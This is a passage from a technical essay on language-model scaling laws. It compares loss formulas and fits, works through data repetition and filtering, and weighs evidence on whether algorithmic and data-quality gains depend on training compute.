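| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within the fitted range | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
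| More data | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Far beyond both | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

The sum explains more than 99% of the variation in loss in the middle of each grid. Its errors grow towards the corners, where a small model is trained on a great deal of text or a large one on very little. A good fit within the range is therefore weak evidence for which formula is right. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found a similar weakness in a separate test, where the Chinchilla law's predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones widened.

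The bottom row matters most to a forecaster, but its results are the least consistent. The extra exponent cut the error from 5.17% to 0.70% on Meta's grid, but only from 2.46% to 2.31% on Farseer, a difference no larger than the variation between repeated fits. The samples are also small, with three runs on Meta's grid and seven on Farseer. When Videau and colleagues fitted the Skaling formula only to low-compute runs along the edges of the Farseer grid, using about a tenth of the compute, its error on the same seven runs was 1.51%. An exactly correct formula shouldn't predict worse when fitted to more data. Repeated fits vary enough that this could be chance, but the formula may be missing something about the largest runs.

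Li and colleagues had proposed their own law for the Farseer runs, which is more flexible than the sum: it has nine fitted constants and lets the effect of data change with model size. In Meta's comparison, its error on the Farseer runs with more data was 4.13%, worse than the sum's. Videau and colleagues say that the nine-constant law is hard to fit, so the error may be due to poor fitting as much as to the law itself.

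In every fit, k was below 1. It was between 0.31 and 0.45 on the two grids, and between 0.77 and 0.90 on a set of runs trained on code and on the original Chinchilla measurements. On the Chinchilla measurements, the two formulas predicted about equally well. Skaling was slightly better for more data and slightly worse for larger models. Some of the variation in k may come from how the runs were tuned, and some from the difficulty of telling a low k from a high floor.

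An independent team has since found nearly the same exponent, with k at 0.41 and a standard error of 0.03. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained models of six sizes, from 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens. (OpenEuroLLM is a European project to build open language models.) For each combination of size and data, they tried a range of learning rates and batch sizes and kept the best run. When they fitted both formulas to the smaller models and predicted the loss of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the typical error was 0.0174 with the sum and 0.0056 with Skaling.

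The sum's errors also followed a pattern. It underestimated how much extra data helped big models and overestimated how much a bigger model helped when data was scarce, as a k below 1 implies. The replication used different training text and a different training schedule, so Meta's recipe alone can't explain the interaction. But Ajroldi and colleagues tested their extrapolations over only about one order of magnitude, and they say it is unclear whether the fit would hold far beyond that range.

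The choice of formula can change how a developer should divide compute between model size and training data. When the Chinchilla law is fitted to the Farseer grid and extended to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the grid's largest run, it gives a best ratio of about 380 tokens per parameter. Skaling and two estimates made without any formula give 20 to 40. The best ratio falls as compute grows on Farseer but rises on Meta's own grid. Differences in training text may be part of the reason. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) notes that, for a budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula gave a best model size of 40 billion parameters on one collection of web text, while another of their methods gave 73 billion on a different collection.

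None of this prevents a forecaster from treating compute as a single input, as long as developers keep model size and data in balance. Along the path of best balance, Ajroldi and colleagues estimate that

L = 1.03 + 60.9 × C^(−0.084)

where C is compute. Ten times the compute then removes about 18% of the reducible loss at any scale. A developer who leaves that path, perhaps by training a small model for a very long time so that it will be cheap to run, gets a higher loss from the same compute. How much higher depends on k.

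### Where a product fits better

Some researchers have found that a product fits better, mainly in fine-tuning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, took models of 1 billion to 16 billion parameters and fine-tuned them for translation and summarisation. Their formula is

L = A/(X^α × F^β) + E

where F is the number of fine-tuning examples and X is one other factor, such as model size or the amount of text in the original training. They compared it with a sum on English–German translation, using runs that they had left out of the fit. With model size as X, the average error was 0.0048 for the product and 0.0079 for the sum. With the amount of original training text as X, it was 0.0068 and 0.0069.

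This is weak evidence for a product. Most of its advantage for model size comes from fine-tuning that adjusts every parameter, where the product's error was 0.0052 and the sum's was 0.012. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, the sum did slightly better (0.0045 against 0.0047). Zhang and colleagues say that the two formulas perform similarly, and they adopted the product because its average error was a little lower. They also fitted the formulas to only four model sizes before predicting the fifth, and some predictions for the 16-billion-parameter models were far off.

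The evidence from dense retrieval is stronger. A dense retrieval system turns questions and documents into lists of numbers and finds the documents whose numbers lie closest to the question's. Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, fine-tuned five sizes of BERT, a small language model from 2018, on seven amounts of data, from 5,000 to 320,000 pairs of questions and documents. They repeated the data until each model began to overfit, and recorded the lowest loss it reached. On logarithmic axes the results formed nearly parallel straight lines, as a product would. The comparison of fits across all 35 combinations was:

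| Formula | Share of variation explained | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product | 0.99 | 0.035 |
| Sum | 0.96 | 0.076 |
| Kaplan's formula | 0.88 | 0.133 |

The product fit best, with one fewer constant than either of the other formulas. When Fu and Zhan left out each model size in turn and predicted its results from the others, the average error was 3.3%. When they fitted the product only to smaller models with less data and predicted the four largest combinations, the error was 4.5%. They ran these tests only for the product, so the comparison between formulas rests on the same runs that all three were fitted to. The poor result for Kaplan's formula probably reflects a failed fit, because one of its exponents came out above 7,000.

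They also tested the advice that follows from the product. According to the sum, the best use of the compute was a medium-sized model with about 41,000 examples. According to the product, it was a larger model with about 22,000. In the closest real runs, the larger model reached a loss of 0.690 and the medium one 0.720, although the larger one used 8% more compute. The product's advice was good in this range, but following it literally would mean using ever larger models and fewer examples until no examples were left.

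Fu and Zhan explain the result by saying that a larger model helps more when there is enough data, but their formula implies the opposite. With their fitted exponents, going from 5,000 to 320,000 examples multiplies every loss by 0.42, so the reduction in loss from using a larger model also shrinks to 42% of what it was, while the ratio between the two models' losses stays the same. Their explanation would be a reason to expect a k below 1.

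Part of the explanation may be that a sum can look like a product over a limited range. If the size term and the data term are about equal, a 1% fall in the size term lowers the total by only about 0.5%. On logarithmic axes the surface is then nearly a plane, with slopes of about half α and half β, and a plane on those axes is a product of power laws. Fu and Zhan's fits show this pattern. The exponents are 0.31 and 0.36 in the sum and 0.16 and 0.21 in the product, roughly half as large. For their second-smallest model with 40,000 examples, the two terms of the sum are close to equal, at 0.52 and 0.45.

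This can't be the full explanation, because the sum would then have fitted the full grid at least as well as the product, and it didn't. Fine-tuning may differ from pretraining. The larger BERT models had already learned more from their original training, whereas every model in the pretraining grids starts untrained. The two kinds of experiment also measure loss on different tasks, and we have seen that a change of scale can turn one formula into another. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Fu and Zhan fitted a formula with k free, which would have shown how close their data is to a product.

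The range of model and data sizes tested matters in pretraining too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, distinguishes models too small to represent what more data would teach them from models with too little data to train their extra parameters. It treats scaling laws as local empirical models because the slopes can differ between regimes. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* likewise warns that the right formula may depend on the architecture and the range of sizes. An experimenter who samples only one regime can therefore measure its slope accurately but learn very little about how model size and data interact.

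### When the supply of text runs out

So far D has mostly meant fresh text. A developer who runs out can train on the same text several times, and then D no longer measures how much the model has to learn from. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues dealt with this by converting repeated tokens into a smaller number of fresh ones. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, give the conversion as

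D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If R* were 15, four passes over the text would be worth as much as one pass over 3.7U fresh tokens, forty would be worth about 15U, and no number of passes would be worth more than 16U.

This conversion multiplies U by a factor that depends only on the number of repetitions, so doubling the unique text doubles the effective data D′, whether the model is trained on it once or forty times. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D with D′ in the Chinchilla sum. They treated model size similarly, so parameters beyond the best number for the available text count for less and less. The value of a larger model therefore depends on U even though the outer formula is still a sum.

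Xu and colleagues tested what happens when compute is plentiful and only unique text is scarce. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 or 400 million unique tokens. For each combination, they searched for the best number of passes through the data, learning rate and weight decay, which keeps parameter values small to discourage memorisation.

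The benefit of a larger model grew with the amount of unique text. Under the best-fitting formula, going from the smallest model to the largest lowered the loss by about 0.26 with 100 million unique tokens and by about 0.44 with 400 million. The Chinchilla law, fitted to the same runs, gives a reduction of 0.40 in both cases.

Their formula, SoftQ, has the same shape as Skaling, with an extra constraint that ties the two inner exponents together. Xu and colleagues fitted it to the runs with up to 300 million tokens and used it to predict the five runs with 400 million. The typical error was 0.006, against 0.031 for the Chinchilla law and 0.033 for their version of the Muennighoff law. SoftQ also fitted best on a separate set of runs by another team. The exponent that corresponds to k was 0.18 on their own runs and 0.41 on the other team's. The estimated floors also differed greatly (0.31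 and 2.44), so the two values of k are hard to compare, but both are well below 1. Repeated data therefore can't be why Fu and Zhan found a product, since these models were also trained on the same data many times.

The training method changed the effect of model size even more. When the models were trained on 100 million tokens in a single pass, the loss rose with size, from 4.87 for the smallest model to 5.30 for the largest. With repeated data and tuned settings, the loss fell with size, from 3.62 to 3.34. Because the ranking of the models reversed, no rescaling of the loss can remove this interaction, although better tuning of the single-pass runs might.

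These experiments are very small by current standards, with at most 1.4 billion parameters and 400 million unique tokens, but they show how the choice of formula affects the multipliers that forecasters rely on. Xu and colleagues also tried training models on copies of the text with some tokens hidden, and estimated how much extra unique text would have given the same improvement. For models trained on 200 million tokens, the estimate was 6% more text using the Chinchilla law and 34% more using SoftQ.

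## Is a better algorithm worth the same multiple of compute at every scale?

Developers also lower the loss by improving the algorithm, which here means the design of the network and the procedure that trains it. The eight-month halving time mentioned earlier comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. To get a single rate, they assumed that a year of progress cuts the compute needed by the same factor in small and large training runs. Later experiments suggest that a few of the most important improvements cut it by a far larger factor in large runs.

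### A constant gain each year

Ho and colleagues collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text. They took the Chinchilla law and replaced model size N and training tokens D with "effective" values that grow with the year of publication, Y:

N_eff = N × exp(a × (Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × exp(b × (Y − Y0))

Y0 is a reference year, and a and b are constants estimated from the results. If a were 0.5, a model would do as well as one 1.65 times its size published a year earlier. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the two gains multiply, and effective compute grows by a factor of exp(a + b) each year even without more hardware. If parameter efficiency and data efficiency each doubled every 16 months, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every eight months.

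The preferred version of this formula gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the estimates amount to a gain of about 22,000-fold, while actual training compute grew about a million-fold.

Neither a nor b depends on N or D, so under this formula the methods of 2023 have the same advantage over those of 2014 at every size. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants, including three that allowed for different or changing scaling exponents. Those three typically explained 88% to 91% of the variation in results left out of the fit, compared with about 91% for the preferred formula. We therefore can't learn much from the historical record about whether the gain is constant, partly because new algorithms and bigger training runs arrived together.

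Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000-fold gain for this reason. No pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. They also warned that recent innovations might do little for small models, and said they had no compelling evidence that a tiny model with every modern improvement could match a much larger one.

### Why the multiplier can change

Suppose the reducible loss is k × C^(−α) with the old algorithm and k′ × C^(−α′) with the new one. The constants k and k′ set the height of each curve, and the exponents α and α′ set how steeply it falls. A model trained with the new algorithm and compute C matches a model trained with the old algorithm and compute C_old when

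k × C_old^(−α) = k′ × C^(−α′)

Solving for C_old and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

CEG = C_old / C = (k/k′)^(1/α) × C^(α′/α − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is constant. If the new algorithm has the larger exponent, the gain grows without limit as compute increases. Even exponents as close as 0.050 and 0.055 make the gain proportional to C^0.1, so it rises by 26% with each tenfold increase in compute and tenfold over ten orders of magnitude.

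Curves with different exponents also have to cross somewhere. Below the crossing point, the gain is less than 1, so the old algorithm is better. A researcher who tests a new algorithm only in small runs could therefore reject one that would be better at large scale.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first looked for the 22,000-fold gain in small models and couldn't find it. They ran ablations, experiments that swap one modern component of a network for an older one and measure how much more compute the network needs. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the move to a new type of network, together gave a 7.9-fold gain at small scale. Including other papers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total gain was about 76-fold.

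They then tested whether the largest change, from LSTMs to Transformers, was worth more at larger scales. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. A Transformer, a design from 2017, processes all the tokens in a passage together and lets each one draw directly on those before it. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of up to 29 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They also trained a "Retro" Transformer, which has four older components in place of modern ones. The fitted exponents were:

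| Network | Exponent on compute |
| --- | --- |
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |

An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an analysis from August 2026, gives the gap by compute: about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 28-fold at 10^17. The gain therefore grew 4.7 times over a hundredfold increase in compute, or about 2.2 times for each tenfold increase. The formula gives almost the same slope. With the exponents of the LSTM and the Retro Transformer, α′/α − 1 is 0.33, and 10^0.33 is 2.1. (C is the Transformer's compute here. Against the LSTM's own compute, the same gap grows about 1.8 times per tenfold increase.)

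If this trend continued up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, the gain would be about 1,400-fold. Their extrapolation gives 1,309. A forecaster who measured a sixfold gain in a small experiment and assumed it held at every scale would underestimate the gain at the 2023 level by a factor of more than 200.

Ho and colleagues had estimated a much smaller gain for the Transformer, 7.2-fold at 10^25 FLOP, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Their estimate at 10^22 FLOP was 6.6-fold, so it barely depends on compute. But they had assumed that the Transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale, estimated at 4.6%. That gives both kinds of network the same exponents, so the fit couldn't have found a gain that grows strongly with compute. Gundlach and colleagues support their own figure with a 60-fold gain cited from Ho and colleagues' paper,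 but that gain comes from an earlier comparison on one translation benchmark, which Ho and colleagues quote as an illustration.

Speech models provide better evidence that the exponents differ. Gundlach and colleagues note that Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that Transformers also improve more steeply than LSTMs as acoustic models grow. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites the same work as evidence that LSTMs are more efficient at small scales, as they would be if the curves crossed. The fitted curves for text cross at around 10^13 FLOP, well below the compute used in the smallest runs.

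Some algorithmic changes seem to give nearly the same gain at every scale. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a network's parameters during training, and the popular optimizer Adam beat an older one, SGD, by a factor of about 1.67 in a small Transformer. The two optimizers had close to equal scaling exponents, although training with SGD was less stable. Gundlach and colleagues also treat the modern Transformer's gain over the Retro Transformer as constant. The exponents for these two Transformers, 0.089 and 0.093, are close, but if the difference between them is real, the gain would still double over seven orders of magnitude of compute.

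### A gain from dividing compute better

Developers can also save compute without changing the network at all. Kaplan and colleagues' advice to put most new compute into bigger models differs from the Chinchilla advice at some scales more than at others. Gundlach and colleagues took the Chinchilla law as correct and calculated how much compute a developer who followed Kaplan's advice would waste. Their formula gives the following gains from switching:

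| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from switching to the Chinchilla division |
| --- | --- |
| 10^17 | 1.5 |
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^21 | 1.9 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 |
| 10^25 | 46 |

The gain almost disappears around 10^19 FLOP, where the two recipes give nearly the same model, and rises quickly above that. At 10^26 FLOP, Kaplan's recipe gives a model with 34 trillion parameters trained on about 480 billion tokens. The Chinchilla law gives a model about a hundredth of that size, trained on about a hundred times as much text.

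These numbers come entirely from a fitted law, with no new training runs. As Videau and colleagues showed, the Chinchilla law predicts poorly when model size and data are far out of balance, and Kaplan's recipe produces that imbalance. Gundlach and colleagues also say they don't know which recipe many developers followed. The real historical saving could therefore be smaller than the table implies.

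### How much past progress depended on scale

For 2023 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 over an LSTM:

| Change | Gain | Orders of magnitude | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to a Transformer divided as Kaplan advised | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's division to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |

The paper classifies the first two changes as scale-dependent, which gives its headline share of 88%. Not all of that 88% depended on compute growing, because the Transformer was already worth a factor of about 6 at 10^15 FLOP. Only the rise from 6 to 1,309 needed more compute, and it accounts for about two-thirds of the total progress, measured in orders of magnitude.

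The total has changed between versions. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930 for the same period, twice the latest figure, and a scale-dependent share of close to 90%. Forethought, working from an earlier version, reports 21,400, but for 2017 to 2025. The period also affects comparisons with Ho and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues give the 22,000 for 2012 to 2023, although the original calculation starts in 2014. Halving every eight months from 2012 to 2023 would give about 93,000.

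The biggest weakness of the 3,360 figure is how far it extrapolates. With 40 training tokens per parameter, the largest Transformer run used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, almost five orders of magnitude below the 2023 level. To test the result's sensitivity, Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% larger or smaller. When they kept the curve fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they let the curve move away from the measurements, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The first range is the fairer test because an extrapolation should at least agree with the runs it starts from.

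Random error in the fits is much too small to change the gap by 25%, since each exponent has a margin of at most 0.001, but poor tuning could. Removing dropout, a standard method for preventing memorisation, lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, and few researchers have worked out how best to scale LSTMs. Better scaling might give LSTMs a steeper curve and reduce the Transformer's advantage. The Transformer's exponent of 0.093 looks more secure, because it falls inside the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that another team found with the same tokenizer and slightly different data. However, the Chinchilla law has an exponent of about 0.154, so the 352 and the 3.7 come from different loss curves, and their product is only approximate.

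The 22,000 figure is uncertain, so it is a weak check on the reconstruction. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Whitfill that selection effects inflate it by about a factor of ten. The reconstruction's 3,360 is lower than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, but if Whitfill is right, the true figure is nearer 2,200 and the reconstruction is too high.

Better training text could also explain part of the difference. Ho and colleagues can't separate better data from better use of the same data, so their measure of algorithmic progress includes both. Gundlach and colleagues used the same text for every run and left data out of their total. In one large comparison they cite, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, but the creators of a newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain. A gain that large would more than account for the 6.5-fold gap.

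All of these estimates concern how well a model predicts text, which matters to users only because it is related to what the model can do. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth about ten times more pretraining compute, but they leave this out of their own total. Forethought thinks that much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which rewards a model's successful attempts. A model that almost never succeeds gets very little reward to learn from, so this method probably works better on larger models. But nobody has measured how its compute-equivalent gain changes with compute.

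### What would happen if compute stopped growing

Forethought reports that, in the earlier version of the estimates, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the historical growth in compute, but only 155-fold for a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubled every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, which developers can adopt only once. Without it, the doubling time at constant compute would be much longer.

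Algorithmic progress would probably slow if compute stopped growing, which matters for proposals to cap training runs. But Forethought also argues that if each level of compute makes different algorithms useful, progress at 10^18 FLOP is a poor guide to progress at some much higher level where compute might stop. Researchers at that level might find many improvements that nobody could have detected in smaller runs. Nobody can count those improvements in advance, so the past rate of progress at constant compute is weak evidence for or against a slowdown.

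The rate of progress also depends on the algorithm used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who trains the same type of network every year with ever more compute. The network is a modern Transformer with a mixture-of-experts design, in which parts of the network are split into many sections, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. They assume that this design has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer. The algorithm then appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

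The 63% comes entirely from the growth in compute. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows roughly as C^0.33 to C^0.39. Raising 4.1 to those powers shows that the advantage would grow 59% to 73% a year even with no new algorithms. A forecaster who then multiplied this "algorithmic progress" by further growth in compute would assume that the advantage over the LSTM keeps rising, which doesn't help predict how much next year's model will gain over this year's.

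### Gains that grow and gains that shrink

Even the twofold gain for mixture-of-experts may depend on scale. In scaling experiments cited by Forethought, *Towards Greater Leverage* puts the gain at about 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* puts it at 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. Both find that the gain rises with compute, yet the larger estimate is for the smaller scale, so they disagree substantially about its size. Gundlach and colleagues chose 2 as a cautious figure from several comparisons, most of which found a gain of about 2 or less.

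The choice greatly affects the historical total. If the right number at 2023 levels of compute were 7, the total would rise from 3,360 to almost 12,000, and scale-dependent changes would account for about 97% of its orders of magnitude.

Sanderson and colleagues looked for two kinds of improvement among seven well-known algorithms. Compute-independent improvements help about equally at low and high compute, while compute-dependent ones help a lot at high compute but do little, or even harm, at low compute. From published results, they estimate that the Transformer is worth 20 to 50 times as much compute and mixture-of-experts 7 to 11 times. The upper figure for mixture-of-experts is weak evidence because it comes from comparing the processor hours that DeepSeek and Meta reported for training different models on different chips, and the models differed in other ways too.

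They also ran their own tests on small versions of GPT-2. Two of the changes were expected to depend on compute: multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing parts of the calculation, and sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. The others were layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range, rotary position encoding, which represents the order of the tokens, and FlashAttention, a faster way of running the same calculation. The compute-equivalent gains were:

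| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two changes hurt the smaller model and were roughly neutral in the larger one. The table may understate this improvement. The larger model reached a slightly lower loss with either change than without it, so by the paper's definition both gains should have been at least 1.

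The gain from layer normalisation and rotary encoding shrank with scale. Sanderson and colleagues call these techniques compute-independent because they helped at both model sizes, but the combined gain fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size. A forecaster who treated the 3.48 as constant would overstate the gain at the larger size by a factor of almost two.

It is unclear how far this decline would continue. Every model trained for 50,000 steps, but a full run of the larger one takes about 600,000. The experiment therefore mostly measures how fast a model learns early in training, and the larger model was further from the end of its training. Gundlach and colleagues tested similar components by comparing the Retro and modern Transformers over a range of sizes, and found no such decline. Their models were even smaller, so neither experiment establishes what happens at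 the frontier.

### Do small improvements multiply with each other?

A total for algorithmic progress also depends on whether several improvements give their full gains together. The ablations were one test of this. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss:

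| Component changed back | Extra compute needed |
| --- | --- |
| Rule that transforms signals inside the network (SwiGLU to GeLU) | 1.17 times |
| Position encoding (rotary to sinusoidal) | 1.44 times |
| Place of normalisation (before each operation to after it) | 1.87 times |
| Schedule for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05 times |

From such measurements, they calculated that replacing all four kinds of component with older ones should multiply the compute needed by 3.55. The Retro Transformer, which has all four older components, needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. Moving the normalisation alone increased the compute needed by more than switching to all four older components did, so the older components seem to work better with one another than with modern ones. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might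 run far worse than it did in the original.

They describe the gains as "sub-multiplicative", but the improvements can still reinforce each other. Suppose an old design has an efficiency of 1, adding either of two new parts alone leaves it at 1, and adding both raises it to 2. Removing either part from the new design halves its efficiency, so multiplying the two ablation results predicts a total gain of 4. Adding each part alone to the old design shows no gain, so multiplying those results predicts 1. The true gain is 2. The product test from earlier also gives 2, so the parts reinforce each other. An ablation measures each part with all the others present, so for parts like these the product of the ablation results is too high.

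The size of the effect is less certain than the contrast between 3.55 and 1.33 suggests. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to runs above 10^16 FLOP, but the comparison is at a loss that Transformers reach at about 10^15, below the fitted range. Gundlach and colleagues mention in a footnote that reading the gap from individual training curves gives 2.7 instead. They had no fitted curves for most of the single components, so 2.7 is probably the better number to compare with 3.55. With 2.7, the combined gain falls short of the product by about a quarter instead of almost two-thirds, and going back to all four old components raises the compute needed by more than moving the normalisation alone does.

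This correction also affects the historical estimate, because Gundlach and colleagues used the smaller combined gain, 1.33, to calculate the total of 3,360. With 2.7 instead, the total would be about twice as large, and the scale-dependent share would fall from 88% to 81%.

They report a second shortfall, for all the changes since the LSTM, where the product was 21.7 but the measured gain was 7.9. The 21.7 includes the 3.55 from the same four components, though. Dividing that out leaves a factor of about 6 for the move from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, and 6 times 1.33 is very close to 7.9. So the second result adds no independent evidence that gains fail to multiply.

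Sanderson and colleagues worked in the other direction, adding improvements to an older design. For the smaller model, the separate gains from layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention multiply to 3.65, and the measured gain from all three together was 3.48. For the larger model, the product is 1.92 and the measured gain was 1.80. These shortfalls of about 5% are small enough to be noise, so multiplying the gains worked well for these three changes at each size. But multiplying the smaller model's gains would have overestimated the combined gain in the larger model, because the individual gains were smaller there.

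## Does the value of better training data depend on compute?

Two training sets with the same number of tokens can produce very different models. They can differ in their mixture of sources and in quality, which is how much a model learns from each token. If better data gave a constant efficiency gain, a developer could measure the gain in a small run and multiply compute by it at any scale to get effective compute. The main difficulty is that developers usually raise quality by discarding text, which also reduces the amount of data.

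### How filtering leads to repetition

Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) notes that a heavily filtered version, DCLM-Baseline, keeps only about 1% of it, or 3.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, so it would have to train on the filtered text more than five times. The model learns less from each repetition, and eventually it learns more from a new page of mediocre text than from repeating a good one.

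Suppose a developer has a raw pool of 1 trillion tokens, and a filter keeps the best 100 billion. On first reading, each filtered token is worth four raw ones. Repeated tokens lose value according to Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, with R* set to 15 as before. The model's size is fixed, so compute is proportional to the number of tokens processed, and the loss is 2 plus a power law in effective data with an exponent of 0.3. (All these numbers are invented.)

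| Tokens processed | Passes over filtered text | Loss, filtered | Loss, raw | Compute-equivalent gain from filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 billion | 1 | 2.66 | 3.00 | 4.0 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 2.36 | 2.50 | 3.3 |
| 4 trillion | 40 | 2.29 | 2.34 | 1.8 |
| 10 trillion | 100 | 2.29 | 2.27 | 0.8 |
| 40 trillion | 400 | 2.29 | 2.22 | 0.2 |

The curves cross at about 7.6 trillion tokens. The filter saves compute below that point and wastes it above, because by then the model has already learned nearly everything it can from the filtered text. If the supply of filtered text were unlimited, the gain would stay at 4. The interaction in this example therefore comes entirely from the limited supply, and quality on its own acts as a constant multiplier.

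Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, found a crossing of this kind in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They started with 128 million image–caption pairs and kept the 10% whose captions best fit the images, using a filter modelled on the one behind LAION, a popular public dataset. After training on 128 million samples (counting repeats), the model trained on filtered data was 7.5 percentage points more accurate than the one trained on unfiltered data, averaged over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million samples, the unfiltered data gave better results. By then, training had used each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair three or four times.

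The best share of pairs to keep also changed with the number of samples. At 32 million samples, keeping the top 10–20% worked best and keeping the top 40% worked worst, but this order reversed at 640 million.

To predict where such reversals happen, Goyal and colleagues model the error as a × n^b + d, where n is the number of samples seen, d is the irreducible error, and b is a negative exponent that measures how useful the data is. They assume that repetition weakens the exponent, so that after k earlier viewings it becomes b × (1/2)^(k/τ), where the half-life τ is the number of viewings that halves it. A strict filter starts with a better exponent but leaves less data, which repeats more often, so the exponent shrinks faster. The crossing at 35 passes may not carry over to bigger datasets, because CLIP learns by comparing pairs. A pool ten times larger offers a hundred times as many comparisons,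 so the filtered data might stay useful for longer.

### Should a developer with more data filter more or less?

An earlier result seems to point the other way. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) studied data pruning, which means ranking training examples by difficulty and discarding some of them. Its theory covers a perceptron, a very simple network that sorts inputs into two classes, for which examples are harder the closer they lie to the boundary between the classes. Keeping the easy examples works best when data is scarce, because the model still has to learn roughly where the boundary is. When data is plentiful, the easy examples are redundant, and it is better to keep the hard ones, which add detail. A larger network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, showed the same switch.

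In this theory, the developer should also keep a smaller fraction of the data as the original dataset grows, so that the error continues to fall exponentially with the size of the pruned dataset. If the fraction stays fixed, the error eventually returns to the usual power law.

So a developer has reason to prune more when it has more data, and to filter less when it has more compute for the same data. These findings are compatible because the best share of data to discard depends on how much training a developer plans relative to the supply of text or images. A developer whose compute and data both grow tenfold has no general reason to change that share.

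The practical gains from aggressive pruning are also in doubt. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score each example and keep the top scorers generally perform badly when they keep 30% of the data or less. The exponential improvement would require keeping small fractions, so these methods couldn't beat the power law.

### With enough compute, is no filter best?

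Mohri and colleagues tested the extreme case in language models, with enough compute to train on a small dataset for as long as it helped. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
| --- | --- |
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Not too much repetition within a document | 45.3% |
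| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, then removal of duplicates and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

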